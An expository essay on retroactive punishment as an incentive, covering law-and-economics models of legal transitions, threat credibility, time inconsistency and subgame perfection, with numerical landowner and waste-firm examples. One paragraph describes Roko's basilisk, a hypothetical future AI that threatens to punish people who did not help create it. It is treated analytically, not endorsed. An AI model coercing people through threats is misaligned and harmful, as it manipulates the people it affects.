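# Retroactive punishment as an incentive: how a penalty decided after the act can influence the act

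## How a later punishment can matter to an earlier act

Retroactive punishment is a penalty for an act that someone did before anyone had announced the penalty, or before the agent who imposes it existed. The familiar form is a statute that penalizes conduct from before it was passed. The same structure appears in game theory, where a player who moves second can hurt the player who moved first, and in decision theory, where some writers have asked whether an agent who does not exist yet could put pressure on people alive now. In each case, the target acts first, and the punisher then decides whether to impose a penalty for the act.

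Nothing a punisher decides after an act (time 2) can cause anything at the time of the act (time 1). If a landowner felled an old wood last spring, a fine this autumn cannot undo the felling. Jeremy Bentham (1789) therefore argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that a state ought not to punish where punishment "must be inefficacious", meaning that it "cannot act so as to prevent the mischief". His first example was a law that sets the penalty only after the act.

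His next entry is the penalty that exists but of which the target has had no notice. A law that nobody has heard of is as useless for prevention as having no law, because in both cases the target has no penalty to consider when deciding. The target is influenced by the expectation of punishment, which exists at time 1 and has still earlier causes. A farmer who brings in the hay on Monday because of Tuesday's rain is responding to a forecast rather than to the rain itself, and both the forecast and the rain come from the same weather out at sea. In the same way, a statute, the habits of a court or the known temper of a ruler can produce both the expectation at time 1 and the punishment at time 2.

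The punishment people expect can therefore differ from the one imposed. *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, explains that predicting ordinary crime requires knowing the chance and size of the sanction as people perceive them, whatever the true figures are. An authority may keep its detection rate secret in the hope that people will overestimate it. Extra policing deters no offenders until they notice it. Bentham's conclusion is therefore right about a penalty that the target did not foresee, but his list omits the case of a target who anticipates a law before it exists.

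### Four cases

Suppose the landowner would lose 100 in timber by leaving the wood standing, and the penalty for felling it would be 1,000. The landowner might come to expect that penalty in several ways.

In the simplest situation, the town council has announced the fine and the same council will hear the case. This is ordinary deterrence, in which an authority announces a penalty before the act and imposes it afterwards. It is not retroactive punishment, but here too the council decides whether to collect the fine only after the trees are down. In *Credible Criminal Enforcement*, Baker and Miceli (2003) set out the order of events, which they say economic models of crime usually leave out. The enforcer announces a policy, potential offenders decide what to do, the enforcer decides whether to carry the policy out, and the round begins again. Once the offenders have decided, punishment can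 no longer deter them in that round, so catching and jailing them only costs money. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best beforehand is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

Suppose an election replaces the council between the felling and the hearing. The announcement is the same, but imposing the fine now falls to a new council that never promised to do so. The landowner must predict the decisions of people who may not share the old council's reasons and, if the delay is long enough, may not have been born yet.

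In the third case there is no announcement, but the landowner could see a penalty coming. For example, neighbouring towns might have banned felling, and the council might have begun to discuss a ban that would cover the past year. Doménech-Pascual and Peinado (2025), in *Retroactivity in Criminal Law*, call a law retroactive when it changes the costs or benefits of a decision that someone made before its enactment. In criminal law, an ex post facto law makes a past act an offence or increases its penalty. The US Supreme Court's definition, recorded in a commentary on the American constitution's *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 3*, depends on whether the act was punishable in that manner when the person committed it. In Doménech-Pascual and Peinado's model, the person deciding whether to act already counts the sanction that the legislature might set later, weighted by the chance that it will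 do so. How well real people make that forecast is a separate, empirical question.

The last case is a punisher that does not exist at time 1. Settlers might found a town beside the wood in thirty years and hold the wood's former owner to account. A purer example comes from the literature on Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who failed to help create it. In the version on LessWrong, the community blog where the idea first appeared, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that nobody has yet run. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist. The threat is effective because she knows the code, even though Bob does not exist when she decides. Her knowledge of Bob is an extreme assumption, and the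 landowner has no such access to the minds of future settlers.

### When the threat is large enough

The same calculation covers all four cases. Let *c* be the cost of complying and *S* the size of the penalty. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if the target does not comply, and *r* the chance of punishment if it does. A target that complies pays *c* for certain and still faces an average loss of *rS*. A target that defies pays nothing now and faces an average loss of *pS*. Complying is cheaper when *c* + *rS* is less than *pS*, which is to say when

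*c* < *S* × (*p* − *r*).

The right-hand side is the threat's value as an incentive. If the landowner puts the chance of a fine at 30% after felling the wood and 5% after leaving it alone, the threat is worth 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. That is more than 100, so the landowner leaves the wood standing. If the chances are 30% and 25%, the threat is worth only 50 and the landowner fells the wood. Only the chance of being fined after complying differs between the two cases. With these amounts, the threat works only if felling raises the chance of a fine by more than ten percentage points.

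Courts sometimes convict innocent people, so it is reasonable to include a chance of punishing the wrong person. Polinsky and Shavell, following earlier work by Ivan Png, say that acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both reduce deterrence. Suppose investigators look into half of all landowners, and of those they investigate, they mistakenly acquit 40% of the guilty and convict 10% of the innocent. A guilty landowner then has a 30% chance of being convicted, and an innocent one has a 5% chance. If investigators instead convict half of the innocent landowners they investigate, an innocent landowner's chance rises to 25% and the penalty no longer deters, even though a guilty landowner's chance is still 30%.

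The inequality assumes that the target cares only about average losses. Someone who dreads a small chance of ruin will comply even when the expected penalty is smaller. The inequality also gives full weight to a penalty in the distant future, which few people do. A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on the next period relative to the present one. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a penalty ten years away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, so the threat worth 250 falls to about 87. The landowner then fells the wood even at the favourable odds. Retroactive punishment is often delayed, so this correction will often matter.

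### Conditional punishment

Under the inequality, a threat has force only if the punishment is conditional, meaning that it is more likely for those who did the act than for those who did not. If *p* equals *r*, the right-hand side is zero however large *S* is. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a man who says he will shoot if another person takes one more step. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes him to show that this threat deters only because it implies a promise: "And if you stop I won't." The book introduction *When Do Threats Work?* uses an older example, King Lear's fool, who complains that he is whipped for speaking the truth, for lying, and sometimes for keeping quiet. Because he may be whipped whatever he does, the threat does not stop him from saying what he likes.

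Most of the evidence comes from diplomacy, where threats fail surprisingly often. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts, according to *When Do Threats Work?*. Weak threats are a poor explanation when the country making them is so strong. Another explanation is that targets expect to be punished even if they comply. In the 1990s, Iraq's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, so *r*, in the terms above, had risen to equal *p*. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them.

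Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem that *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) calls the assurance dilemma. A punisher who builds up the means to punish might raise *p* from 30% to 60% but also raise *r* from 5% to 55%, so that a threat once worth 250 is now worth 50. Cebul and colleagues tested something close to this in a survey experiment about an imaginary dispute with China, using a nationally representative sample of Americans. When China was described as more powerful, its threats were more credible and its assurances less so. A record of restraint after earlier disputes made its assurances more credible, and respondents were more willing to give way when both the threat and the assurance were credible.

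The participants were members of the public answering questions about a made-up crisis, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for what governments do. One of the case histories is also harder to explain, because Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 under the threat implied by the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had made much effort to reassure it. *When Do Threats Work?* answers that the concession was only partial, and that a severe enough penalty leads targets to accept a bigger risk of suffering it even if they comply. The inequality allows for this because a large *S* can make up for a small gap between the chances, as long as there is some gap.

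A punisher who comes later has more trouble ensuring that people who met its demands are treated better than people who didn't. It may have poor records of who did what, and may never have had a chance to show restraint towards anyone. There may also be several possible punishers with different demands, and then satisfying one gives no protection from the others.

### What the chance of punishment consists of

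The 30% chance of punishment after defiance is the product of the chance that the punisher will exist at time 2, the chance that it will be able to identify the act if it exists, and the chance that it will choose to punish if it can identify the act. For example, chances of 75%, 80% and 50% give 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 30%.

The punisher's existence matters to both sides of the comparison, because a punisher that never exists punishes neither the guilty nor the innocent. If only the chance of existence varies and everything else in the example stays fixed, including the rate at which the punisher would hit people who complied, the threat is worth about 333 times that chance. The landowner then complies as long as that chance is above 30%. This assumes that the landowner's choice doesn't affect whether the punisher comes to exist, an assumption that Roko's basilisk drops. Identification makes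 *p* differ from *r*. A punisher that cannot tell who felled a wood has to punish everyone, punish nobody or pick at random, and none of these gives anyone a reason to leave the trees alone.

For an established court, the answer to the first question is nearly certain, and the answer to the second depends on police work. The third question is the difficult one in all four cases. A threat is credible if the punisher will have reason to carry it out when the time comes, and at time 2 that reason is often hard to see. The usual remedy is commitment, which means fixing a later choice in advance so that the agent can no longer profit by changing its mind. The lecture notes *credible commitments* give the example of the American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War. An invading army would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of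 the war after that, even if it cared little about Europe itself.

The difficulty is easiest to state in causal decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as taking the link between an act and its possible outcomes to be causal and not merely evidential. A target who reasons this way has no special problem, because leaving the wood alone at time 1 lowers the chance of a fine at time 2 by ordinary forward causation. The puzzle is why the punisher would carry out the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argued in a 2014 comment reproduced there that punishing cannot improve the past, so a punisher who considers only causal consequences would spend resources for no gain. This is right for a one-time act, and a target who can work it out will expect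 no punishment. But a punisher who will face other targets later may gain by making them take notice.

### Deterrence, retribution and incapacitation

People also punish for reasons other than influencing the act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capital Punishment* draws the usual distinction between retributivism, which justifies punishment by what past conduct deserves, and consequentialism, which justifies it by effects such as deterrence and incapacitation. A retributivist can hold that the landowner deserves the fine even if no landowner could have foreseen it. That claim may be unfair, but it isn't undermined by the fact that a later fine cannot cause an earlier act.

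Incapacitation, such as prison or the loss of a driving licence, prevents a person from doing more harm from time 2 onward. The past act serves as evidence of what the person will do next. Polinsky and Shavell note that the same reasoning could even support locking up a dangerous person who has committed no crime. They also point out that the right size of a sanction depends on the chance of catching the offender when the aim is deterrence, but only on how dangerous the person now is when the aim is incapacitation. In their simplest model of deterrence, the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of capture, so a harm of 100 calls for a fine of 400 if the state catches one offender in four and 1,000 if it catches one in ten.

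The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* explains that philosophers of law often distinguish punishment, which expresses condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. The distinction affects the incentive only to the extent that the target minds being condemned, which adds to *S*.

A punisher's motive can still affect the incentive by making punishment more or less likely. Suppose the settlers who will one day live beside the wood are known to be vindictive, and would fine its former owner out of anger rather than to deter anyone. Unlike the purely forward-looking punisher, they still have a reason to punish after the act is done. A landowner who knows this has more reason to leave the trees standing than one who expects the settlers to be sensible.

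## How people respond to a penalty that has not been enacted

A landowner who wants to fell a wood can look up the current fine, but has to guess at one that the council has not enacted. The landowner must estimate how likely people are to decide later that the felling was harmful and penalise it, and how large the penalty would be. In the inequality *c* < *S* × (*p* − *r*), *p* includes the chance of a new law, because the council can punish people under that law only if it passes it.

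Ordinary law already requires people to predict decisions that will be made after they act. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) contrasts two ways of protecting a water supply. The legislature can list the substances that nobody may release, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide afterwards which ones qualify. Under the vaguer law, a firm has to predict whether a court will count its waste as hazardous. If everyone expects the court to follow a recent government study, the firm can read the study, and the vague law works almost like a list. A firm worried about a law that has not been passed must predict the legislature's decision as well as the court's, and has no text to start from.

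### The case for applying a new law to old conduct

Most legal writers once thought that people should be able to rely on the law as it stood when they acted (Hasen 2010, *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*). They held that a statute should take effect no earlier than its enactment or public announcement, and that some people who had relied on the old law deserved relief. A common form of relief is grandfathering, which exempts whatever people did before the new law passed.

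The Yale law professor Michael Graetz attacked this view in *Legal Transitions* (1977), an article on income tax, and restated his argument eight years later in *Retroactivity Revisited*. The later article argues that almost any change in the law alters the value of decisions people have already made. Someone who bought a thirty-year tax-exempt bond last year loses nearly all the benefit if Congress repeals the exemption tomorrow, even if the repeal covers only future interest. Graetz also thought it circular to defend exemptions by pointing to what people expect. Taxpayers expect exemptions largely because Congress usually grants them, so the expectation cannot show that Congress ought to. He wanted people to "take precautions based upon their assessment of the probabilities of legislative change", as they already do for changes in technology and demand. If a change would cause very large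 losses, he preferred to delay it or phase it in.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, extended the argument well beyond tax. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treats uncertainty about what the government will do as much like any other uncertainty. He later gave the example of flood plains, where people build too much if they expect the government to pay for flood damage, because they keep the profits in dry years and the government covers their losses from floods. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, argues that a manufacturer who expects relief from a future ban on a dangerous product will likewise make too much of it.

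Suppose a firm can bury its chemical waste or pay 15 more to have it treated. Buried waste has an 80% chance of doing harm of 10 and a 20% chance of poisoning the groundwater and doing harm of 100. The average harm is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, so treatment is worth the extra 15. Current law charges the firm 10, whichever harm occurs. If the firm expects any tougher law to cover only future burials, it compares a charge of 10 with a treatment bill of 15 and buries the waste. If it expects any tougher law to cover old burials too, as the American Superfund law does, it faces an average charge of 28 and pays for treatment.

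A competitor might have seen the danger and treated its waste from the start. If the new law exempts old burials, that competitor has spent 15 to avoid a charge of 10. If the law covers old burials and the waste proves poisonous, the competitor has spent 15 while the firm that buried its waste owes 100. Applying the law to past conduct therefore rewards firms that anticipated it. Even a 20% chance that its waste is poisonous is enough to change the firm's decision.

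Kaplow assumes that everyone knows the government's policy on past conduct in advance and that the government sticks to it. If a government says it won't pay flood relief but always does, people will stop believing it.

According to Hasen, Kaplow's 1986 article mostly favoured laws that take effect on enactment and give no relief to those who lose by them. His narrower case for charging people for earlier conduct applies when the danger existed all along and the regulator was slow to learn of it. Kaplow contrasts this with a product that does no harm until someone invents a technology that it interferes with. Penalising sales made before the invention would discourage production that was harmless at the time.

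Hasen mainly objects that this approach treats a change in the law as if it were a change in the facts. A legislature that grants a tax break encourages people to act on it, whereas nothing about a river encourages people to build beside it. Under the older view, that encouragement was a strong reason for relief when the legislature repealed the break. The objection seems good for the bondholder but is weaker for the waste firm, since a state that permits burial has not encouraged it.

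### A model of the forecast

Doménech-Pascual and Peinado turn the problem into a formal model in their September 2025 working paper. People choose whether to do an act that brings them a private gain *g*. Nobody yet knows how harmful it is. With probability 1 − *q* it does the smaller harm, the law stays as it is, and anyone the state catches pays the original sanction *s*₁. With probability *q* it does the larger harm, and the legislature can replace *s*₁ with a new sanction *s*₂ for people who have already acted. The chance of being sanctioned is *p* either way, and the model leaves out mistaken punishment of people who did not do the act, so *r* is zero. Someone who cares only about averages goes ahead when

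*g* ≥ *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *s*₁ + *q* × *s*₂].

The right-hand side is the average penalty expected before the act. The calculation is the same as the landowner's, except that the gain from the act replaces the cost of complying.

The legislature wants to maximise gains minus harms. In the simplest version, fines cost nothing to impose, because the state shares out the proceeds. The best outcome is then for people to do the act if and only if their gain exceeds the average harm. The legislature achieves this by setting the average penalty equal to the average harm.

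With the waste firm's figures and a 50% chance of being sanctioned, the average penalty should be 28. A single sanction of 56 achieves this. The legislature could instead set the sanction at 20 and raise it retroactively to 200 if the larger harm appears. The average penalty is then 0.5 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200), which is also 28.

| Policy | Sanction if the harm is 10 | Sanction if the harm is 100 | Deters gains below |
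|---|---|---|---|
| One sanction from the start | 56 | 56 | 28 |
| Retroactive increase | 20 | 200 | 28 |
| No retroactive increase | 20 | 20 | 10 |

With the original sanction of 20 and no retroactive increase, the average penalty is 10. Firms that save between 10 and 28 by burying their waste will therefore bury it, although the average harm is 28. A firm that saves 15, for example, leaves society 13 worse off on average.

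Other pairs of sanctions would work equally well, as long as 0.8 × *s*₁ + 0.2 × *s*₂ comes to 56. The legislature could even charge nothing at first and 280 later. Doménech-Pascual and Peinado conclude that when people care only about averages, retroactivity can be part of the best policy but is never necessary. This qualifies Kaplow's argument. The firm buries its waste under a sanction of 20 because that sanction does not reflect the one-in-five chance of serious harm. A retroactive increase could make the firm take that chance into account, but so could a higher sanction from the start.

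But the two methods are equivalent only if the firm knows no more about the danger than the legislature does and cannot find out more. Kaplow points out that the prospect of retroactive liability gives firms a reason to investigate their products. Suppose a laboratory test could tell the firm in advance whether its waste is poisonous. Under the sanctions of 20 and 200, mild waste carries an average penalty of 10 and poisonous waste one of 100. Without the test, the firm that saves 15 by burying would treat all its waste. With the test, it could bury the mild waste and gain 5 in 80% of cases, so the test is worth 4 to it. The firm that saves 60 by burying would use the test to avoid burying poisonous waste, which saves it a loss of 40 in 20% of cases, so the test is worth 8 to it. Under the single sanction of 56, both firms face an average penalty of 28 whatever the test shows, so neither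 would pay for it.

Even under the retroactive rule, some firms would not test. A firm that saves only 5 by burying its waste will always treat it, and one that saves 150 will always bury it. This fits Kaplow's more general observation that it is people with middling gains who find it worthwhile to learn what penalty they would face. The single sanction also stays at 28 if a firm already has private evidence that the chance of poison is 50%, which makes the average harm 55. The retroactive pair of sanctions then gives an average penalty of 55.

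### Risk, sanction costs and trials

Doménech-Pascual and Peinado add complications, most of which they think count against retroactivity. One is risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome. They conclude that a retroactive change in the sanction cannot be optimal if potential offenders are risk-averse.

Their proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a single sanction can produce the right amount of deterrence. Their equations also allow unequal sanctions to produce it. Take a person who has 256 before any fine and who values money by its square root, a common way of representing risk aversion. If caught, this person dislikes an 80% chance of paying 20 and a 20% chance of paying 200 about as much as paying 66 for certain, although the average fine is only 56. The retroactive pair of fines therefore deters too much. The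 legislature could correct this by lowering the larger fine to about 170, which would make the gamble as unwelcome as a certain fine of 56.

There is still a good reason to prefer the single sanction. When the sanction is either 20 or 170, the state collects an average of 50 from each person it catches, compared with 56 under the single sanction, and the people who pay are no better off. This difference of 6 is the cost of making them bear a risk, and nobody gains from it. The paper's measure of social welfare leaves this cost out, so its conclusion is more reasonable than its proof. The conclusion also applies less to large companies, which Kaplow treats as roughly indifferent to risk because their many shareholders each bear a small part of any loss.

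Sanctions can also be expensive to impose. If the cost rises faster than the sanction, a few very large penalties cost more than many moderate ones. Doménech-Pascual and Peinado think this is likely for severe penalties. When prisons are full, the state has to build new ones, and a fine larger than the offender can pay leads to bankruptcy proceedings. Suppose imposing a sanction costs its square divided by 100. The single sanction of 56 then costs about 31 per person caught, while the 20-and-200 pair costs an average of about 83. If the cost is proportional to the sanction, the two policies cost the same.

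They claim that the single sanction also costs less than the pair if the cost rises more slowly than the sanction, but this seems wrong. If the cost is the square root of the sanction, a single sanction of 56 costs about 7.5 to impose and the pair costs about 6.4. Their method finds the point where the marginal costs of the two sanctions are equal. When costs rise more slowly than sanctions, that point is the most expensive way to reach a given level of deterrence.

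Trials also cost money. If a case is awaiting trial and the new law changes only the size of the sanction, the court has to hear the case anyway, so retroactivity does not change the cost. If the court has already decided the case, applying the new law requires paying for a second trial. Retroactivity saves money when the legislature legalises an act before the cases come to court, because the courts can then drop them.

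The exception, where retroactive punishment is useful, is when an act carried no penalty at first. Suppose instead that the milder waste in the example does no harm, the law at first lets anyone bury anything, and each trial costs 20. Without a retroactive penalty, every firm that can save money by burying its waste will do so, causing an average harm of 20. In the model, the best retroactive sanction is 220, which covers the harm of 100 and the average cost of the trial, adjusted for the 50% chance of being sanctioned. This sanction deters every firm that would gain less than 22.

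If a retroactive penalty is possible, a firm that would save 5 by burying its waste treats it instead, and society is better off by 15. A firm that would save 50 buries its waste anyway, and there is a 10% chance that the state will have to pay for a trial, for an expected cost of 2 per firm. If these are the only kinds of firm, retroactivity is worthwhile unless the second kind outnumbers the first by at least eight to one. More generally, it works well when the possible harm is large and likely, trials are cheap, and most people have little to gain from the act.

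Doménech-Pascual and Peinado say it would be even better to penalise the act from the beginning, though they accept that legislatures cannot pass a law against everything that might prove harmful. In this example, that would mean more trials. If burying waste were an offence from the start, half of the firms that did it would face trial, including those whose waste was harmless, at an average cost of 10 per burial. The retroactive law sends firms to court only if the waste turns out to be poisonous, which lowers the average cost to 2. They favour retroactivity when the legislature legalises an act because of the same saving.

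### Bad forecasts and bad laws

*Legal Transitions, Rational Expectations, and Legal Progress* (Logue, 2003) sets out two assumptions that the incentive case for retroactivity relies on. The first is that private parties have rational expectations, meaning they make sensible use of what they know to predict the law. The second is that the law tends to change for the better.

A retroactive sanction can fail if firms forecast poorly. Suppose the waste firm puts the chance of serious harm at 5% when it is really 20%. It then expects an average penalty of 14.5 from the sanctions of 20 and 200, so it buries its waste to save 15. If the firm has never considered that a new law might be passed, the retroactive increase does not affect its decision and only adds to the bill afterwards. The single sanction of 56 is safer because the firm can respond to it correctly without knowing how likely serious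 harm is.

Firms may also expect the legislature not to penalize them retroactively. Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the US House of Representatives, promised in 1985 that "no person should be penalized tomorrow for doing something that's perfectly permissible today". A taxpayer who believed him had no reason to prepare for a retroactive tax, even if a change in the law was very likely.

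The other assumption fails if the new law is a mistake. Doménech-Pascual and Peinado give an example in which a new party wins an election and overestimates the harm an act does. Suppose the harm is known to be 28 and the existing sanction is 56, with the same 50% chance of being sanctioned. A party with a 20% chance of winning believes the harm is 40. The model assumes the party will still want to punish once everyone has acted. If the constitution allows it, the party will set a retroactive sanction of 176, which raises the average penalty to 40. People who foresee this give up acts that would have gained them between 28 and 40, even though the gains exceed the harm. Accurate forecasting makes things worse here, because someone who had never heard of the party would have made the better choice. Kaplow accepts that when a reform is undesirable, relief that weakens its effect is good.

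It is hard to say whether laws generally improve, but there is a little evidence that public opinion on punishment can follow the research. *Can criminology sway the public* builds on an experiment by Kuiper and colleagues in which people who saw scientific evidence about deterrence became less keen on harsher punishment. This does not show that legislatures learn from their mistakes.

Logue thinks both assumptions are likely to hold in two fairly narrow areas. The first is the expansion of product liability, or of safety and environmental regulation, in response to well-confirmed scientific discoveries. The second is action against abusive tax shelters. Manufacturers usually know a good deal about their products, and buyers of complicated tax schemes are sophisticated enough to foresee what might happen to them. The waste firm fits the first area if it follows the research on its chemicals,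 but a household that pours paint down the drain probably does not fit.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the harm

Matthew Adler, a law professor who shares much of Kaplow's moral outlook, grants the two assumptions and still finds the case for retroactivity uncertain. In *Legal Transitions*, he imagines a planner who wants to maximise total well-being and is certain to control a regulatory agency. The planner can apply new rules only to future conduct, or can also fine people whose past conduct broke them and pay back people whose past conduct they allow. Retroactivity should look attractive here, because this planner will make good rules.

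With retroactivity, some people would pay fines they would otherwise have avoided, while others would escape injuries because firms took more care. To compare the outcomes with and without retroactivity, Adler suggests asking which one everyone would prefer, under ideal conditions, if they had an equal chance of being each person in it. He does not know what they would say. If there is no answer, concern for total well-being gives the planner no reason to choose one outcome over the other. Adler suspects that the same is true of a great many regulations, so this is a weak objection to retroactivity in particular. A strict environmental code, for example, saves some lives and costs other people their jobs.

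Many people think retroactive penalties are unfair and would prefer to live without them. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, as economists often assume, the planner has to count this as a loss of well-being. The planner may be able to ignore it on theories that require a person's life to be better in some objective way. Kaplow accepts that such feelings could matter, but says their weight should depend on how strong they are. He doubts they would be very strong if people were used to insuring themselves against changes in the law.

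### When past conduct should be exempt

The argument so far has assumed that a firm can simply pay for its past conduct, but sometimes the firm has built something that still does some good. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber to meet the pollution rules of five years ago. A better scrubber is now available. A new factory should install it, but the old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber to get a small improvement on the first.

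Suppose a factory without a scrubber does harm of 100, an old scrubber reduces this to 30, and a new one reduces it to 10 and costs 40. A new factory that installs the new scrubber spends 40 to prevent harm of 90. A factory that already has the old scrubber would spend 40 to prevent only a further 20, so it is better to keep the old scrubber. A penalty for keeping it could push the owner into spending more than the improvement is worth.

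Shavell limits this argument to precautions that last. A firm that inspects its tanks for leaks should immediately follow a new rule on how often to do so, because last year's inspections don't make this year's any cheaper. He also limits the argument to laws that require a particular standard of care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it does however careful it has been. The old factory would then pay 30 for its remaining harm and would sensibly keep its old scrubber, because a new one would save it only 20. Shavell concludes that Graetz and Kaplow's case against exemptions holds for strict liability but is misleading for most other law. The waste firm's sanctions depend on how much harm the waste does, so they work like strict liability, and Shavell's argument gives no reason to exempt the firm.

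Exemptions can also have bad effects. Shavell notes that American air-pollution law has let owners keep old, dirty power plants running for many years, and even modify them substantially, without losing the exemption. People may also change their behaviour to qualify. Nash writes in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that when a government plans to restrict an activity and give special rights to those already engaged in it, they may do more of it beforehand to secure a larger share of those rights. A firm that expected the state to exempt all existing waste sites might hurry to bury as much as it could. Nash discusses a remedy that is itself retroactive, basing the rights on what people did before the restrictions.

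### Evidence on certainty, severity and delay

No study appears to measure whether people changed their conduct because they expected a retroactive penalty. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would need to know what people thought the legislature would do, and to separate the fear of a retroactive law from the fear of an ordinary one that might pass the next day. The nearest evidence comes from research on penalties already in force.

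*S* and *p* have equal weight in the models above, so doubling the sanction has the same effect as doubling the chance of it. Real offenders seem to respond differently. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a review combining the findings of 34 studies, draws on earlier research in which the certainty of punishment had a stronger and more consistent effect than its severity. The effect of severity also depended on certainty, since a harsh sentence does little to frighten someone who expects to escape it.

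This counts against a retroactive penalty, which usually carries a small chance of a large loss. In the waste example, the retroactive sanction of 200 has a 10% chance of being imposed, while the single sanction of 56 has a 50% chance. If certainty matters more than it does in the model, the single sanction is likely to deter more firms even though the average penalty is the same. The finding also fits poorly with the argument from risk aversion, because a risk-averse person should especially dislike a small chance of a large loss. People may give too little attention to unlikely events. Kaplow mentions evidence that householders underestimate the chance of a serious flood and buy too little insurance, and suggests that firms are less prone to this mistake.

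The review also describes how drug offenders, instead of stopping, take steps to make punishment less likely or milder. A firm that fears a retroactive law can similarly destroy its records of what it buried, which lowers *p* without making the groundwater cleaner. Still, drug offenders are an imperfect guide to how chemical companies behave, and drug offenders already know about the laws they break.

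There is less evidence on delay. *How legal awareness shapes developers' data compliance behavior*, a study of how software developers respond to data-protection law, notes that research in its field concentrates on certainty and severity and often leaves out swiftness. It suggests this may be because emphasizing speed conflicts with caution and fair procedure. This gap matters here because a penalty that depends on a future law will almost always be slow to arrive.

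If people discount the future at a constant rate, delaying a penalty likely weakens its effect by a predictable amount. Suppose the retroactive sanction of 200 would come ten years after the burial, the original sanction of 20 would come at once, and the firm has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. The 200 then counts for about 70, and the average penalty falls from 28 to just under 15, so a firm that saves 15 by burying its waste will bury it. To restore the original effect, the legislature would have to raise the retroactive sanction to about 574, but the firm may no longer exist after ten years to pay it.

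## Why a punisher would carry out the threat once the act is done

A landowner thinking of felling a wood has to guess how likely the council is to go ahead with the fine once the trees are down. The earlier examples used an assumed probability, such as 50%. Game theorists try to work it out from what the punisher would gain or lose by punishing.

Suppose the wood is worth 300 to the council, a hearing would cost the council 60, and any fine goes to the national treasury. The landowner still loses 100 by leaving the wood standing and 1,000 by paying the fine. The council will never face another case like this one.

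| What happens | Landowner's loss | Council's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The landowner leaves the wood standing | 100 | 0 |
| The landowner fells it and the council imposes the fine | 1,000 | 360 |
| The landowner fells it and the council does nothing | 0 | 300 |

Backward induction means solving a game from its last decision to its first. The council decides last. Once the wood is gone, it loses 360 if it holds the hearing and 300 if it doesn't, so it does nothing. The landowner can work this out, and fells the wood because leaving it standing would mean a loss of 100 and felling it means no loss. If the council could have committed itself to holding the hearing, the landowner would have left the wood alone and the council would have lost nothing.

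Raising the fine to a million would not help, because the council would still have no reason to collect it. This is true even if the hearing is inexpensive. Emons (2002) points out in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* that any small cost of collecting a fine makes the threat empty if the government gets nothing out of the money.

Game theorists require a plan to be the best choice at every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects it to reach. They call this standard subgame perfection. The council's plan to punish fails it because the council would drop the plan once the landowner felled the wood. The plan fails even if the landowner believes it and leaves the wood standing, in which case the council never has to act on it and neither side gains by changing course.

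### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples, like Kaplow's, is a flood plain. The government can announce that it will not pay for flood defences there, but once houses are built the defences are worth the cost, and people who foresee this build anyway. The government makes a sensible decision at each stage but ends up worse off than if it had been bound by its announcement. A punisher has the same problem, except that it is tempted to do less than it announced rather than more.

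Boadway and Marceau (1993), in *Time-Consistent Criminal Sanctions*, used this idea to explain why real legal systems rarely follow the classic theory of enforcement. That theory recommends very large sanctions and very little spending on detection, because a huge penalty can deter people even if the state catches few offenders. In a model with a single period, they get the classic result if the authority can commit itself to the sanctions it announces. If it cannot, it imposes the smallest possible sanction and makes no effort to enforce the law. They avoid both extremes only by letting crimes and enforcement recur, so that the authority can build a reputation.

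### What a punisher loses by backing down

Baker and Miceli calculated how valuable a reputation must be for an authority to carry out its threat. In their model, imposing a fine costs nothing but catching offenders costs money, so only the promise to catch them is in doubt. An authority that announces a fine and a detection rate and then backs down saves the cost of detection, but nobody believes its later announcements, and everyone who would gain from offending does so in every later round.

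Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which the gain from offending varies evenly from 0 to 4. Each offence does harm of 2, the maximum fine is 2, and a detection rate of *q* costs 500 × *q*² a round. If *b* is the largest gain, *f* the maximum fine and *D* the harm, the best rate for an authority that can bind itself is

*q* = *Df* / (*b* + *f*²),

which is 4/8, or 50%. The average fine is then 1, which deters the 250 people who would gain less than that. They would have gained 0.5 each on average and done harm of 2, so deterring them is worth 1.5 × 250 = 375. Detection costs 125, and the town is better off by 250 a round.

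Once people have decided whether to offend, the authority can save the 125. In exchange it gives up 250 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth 250 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 125 if δ is at least one third. Baker and Miceli's general condition for this example is

δ ≥ *b* / (2*b* + *f*²).

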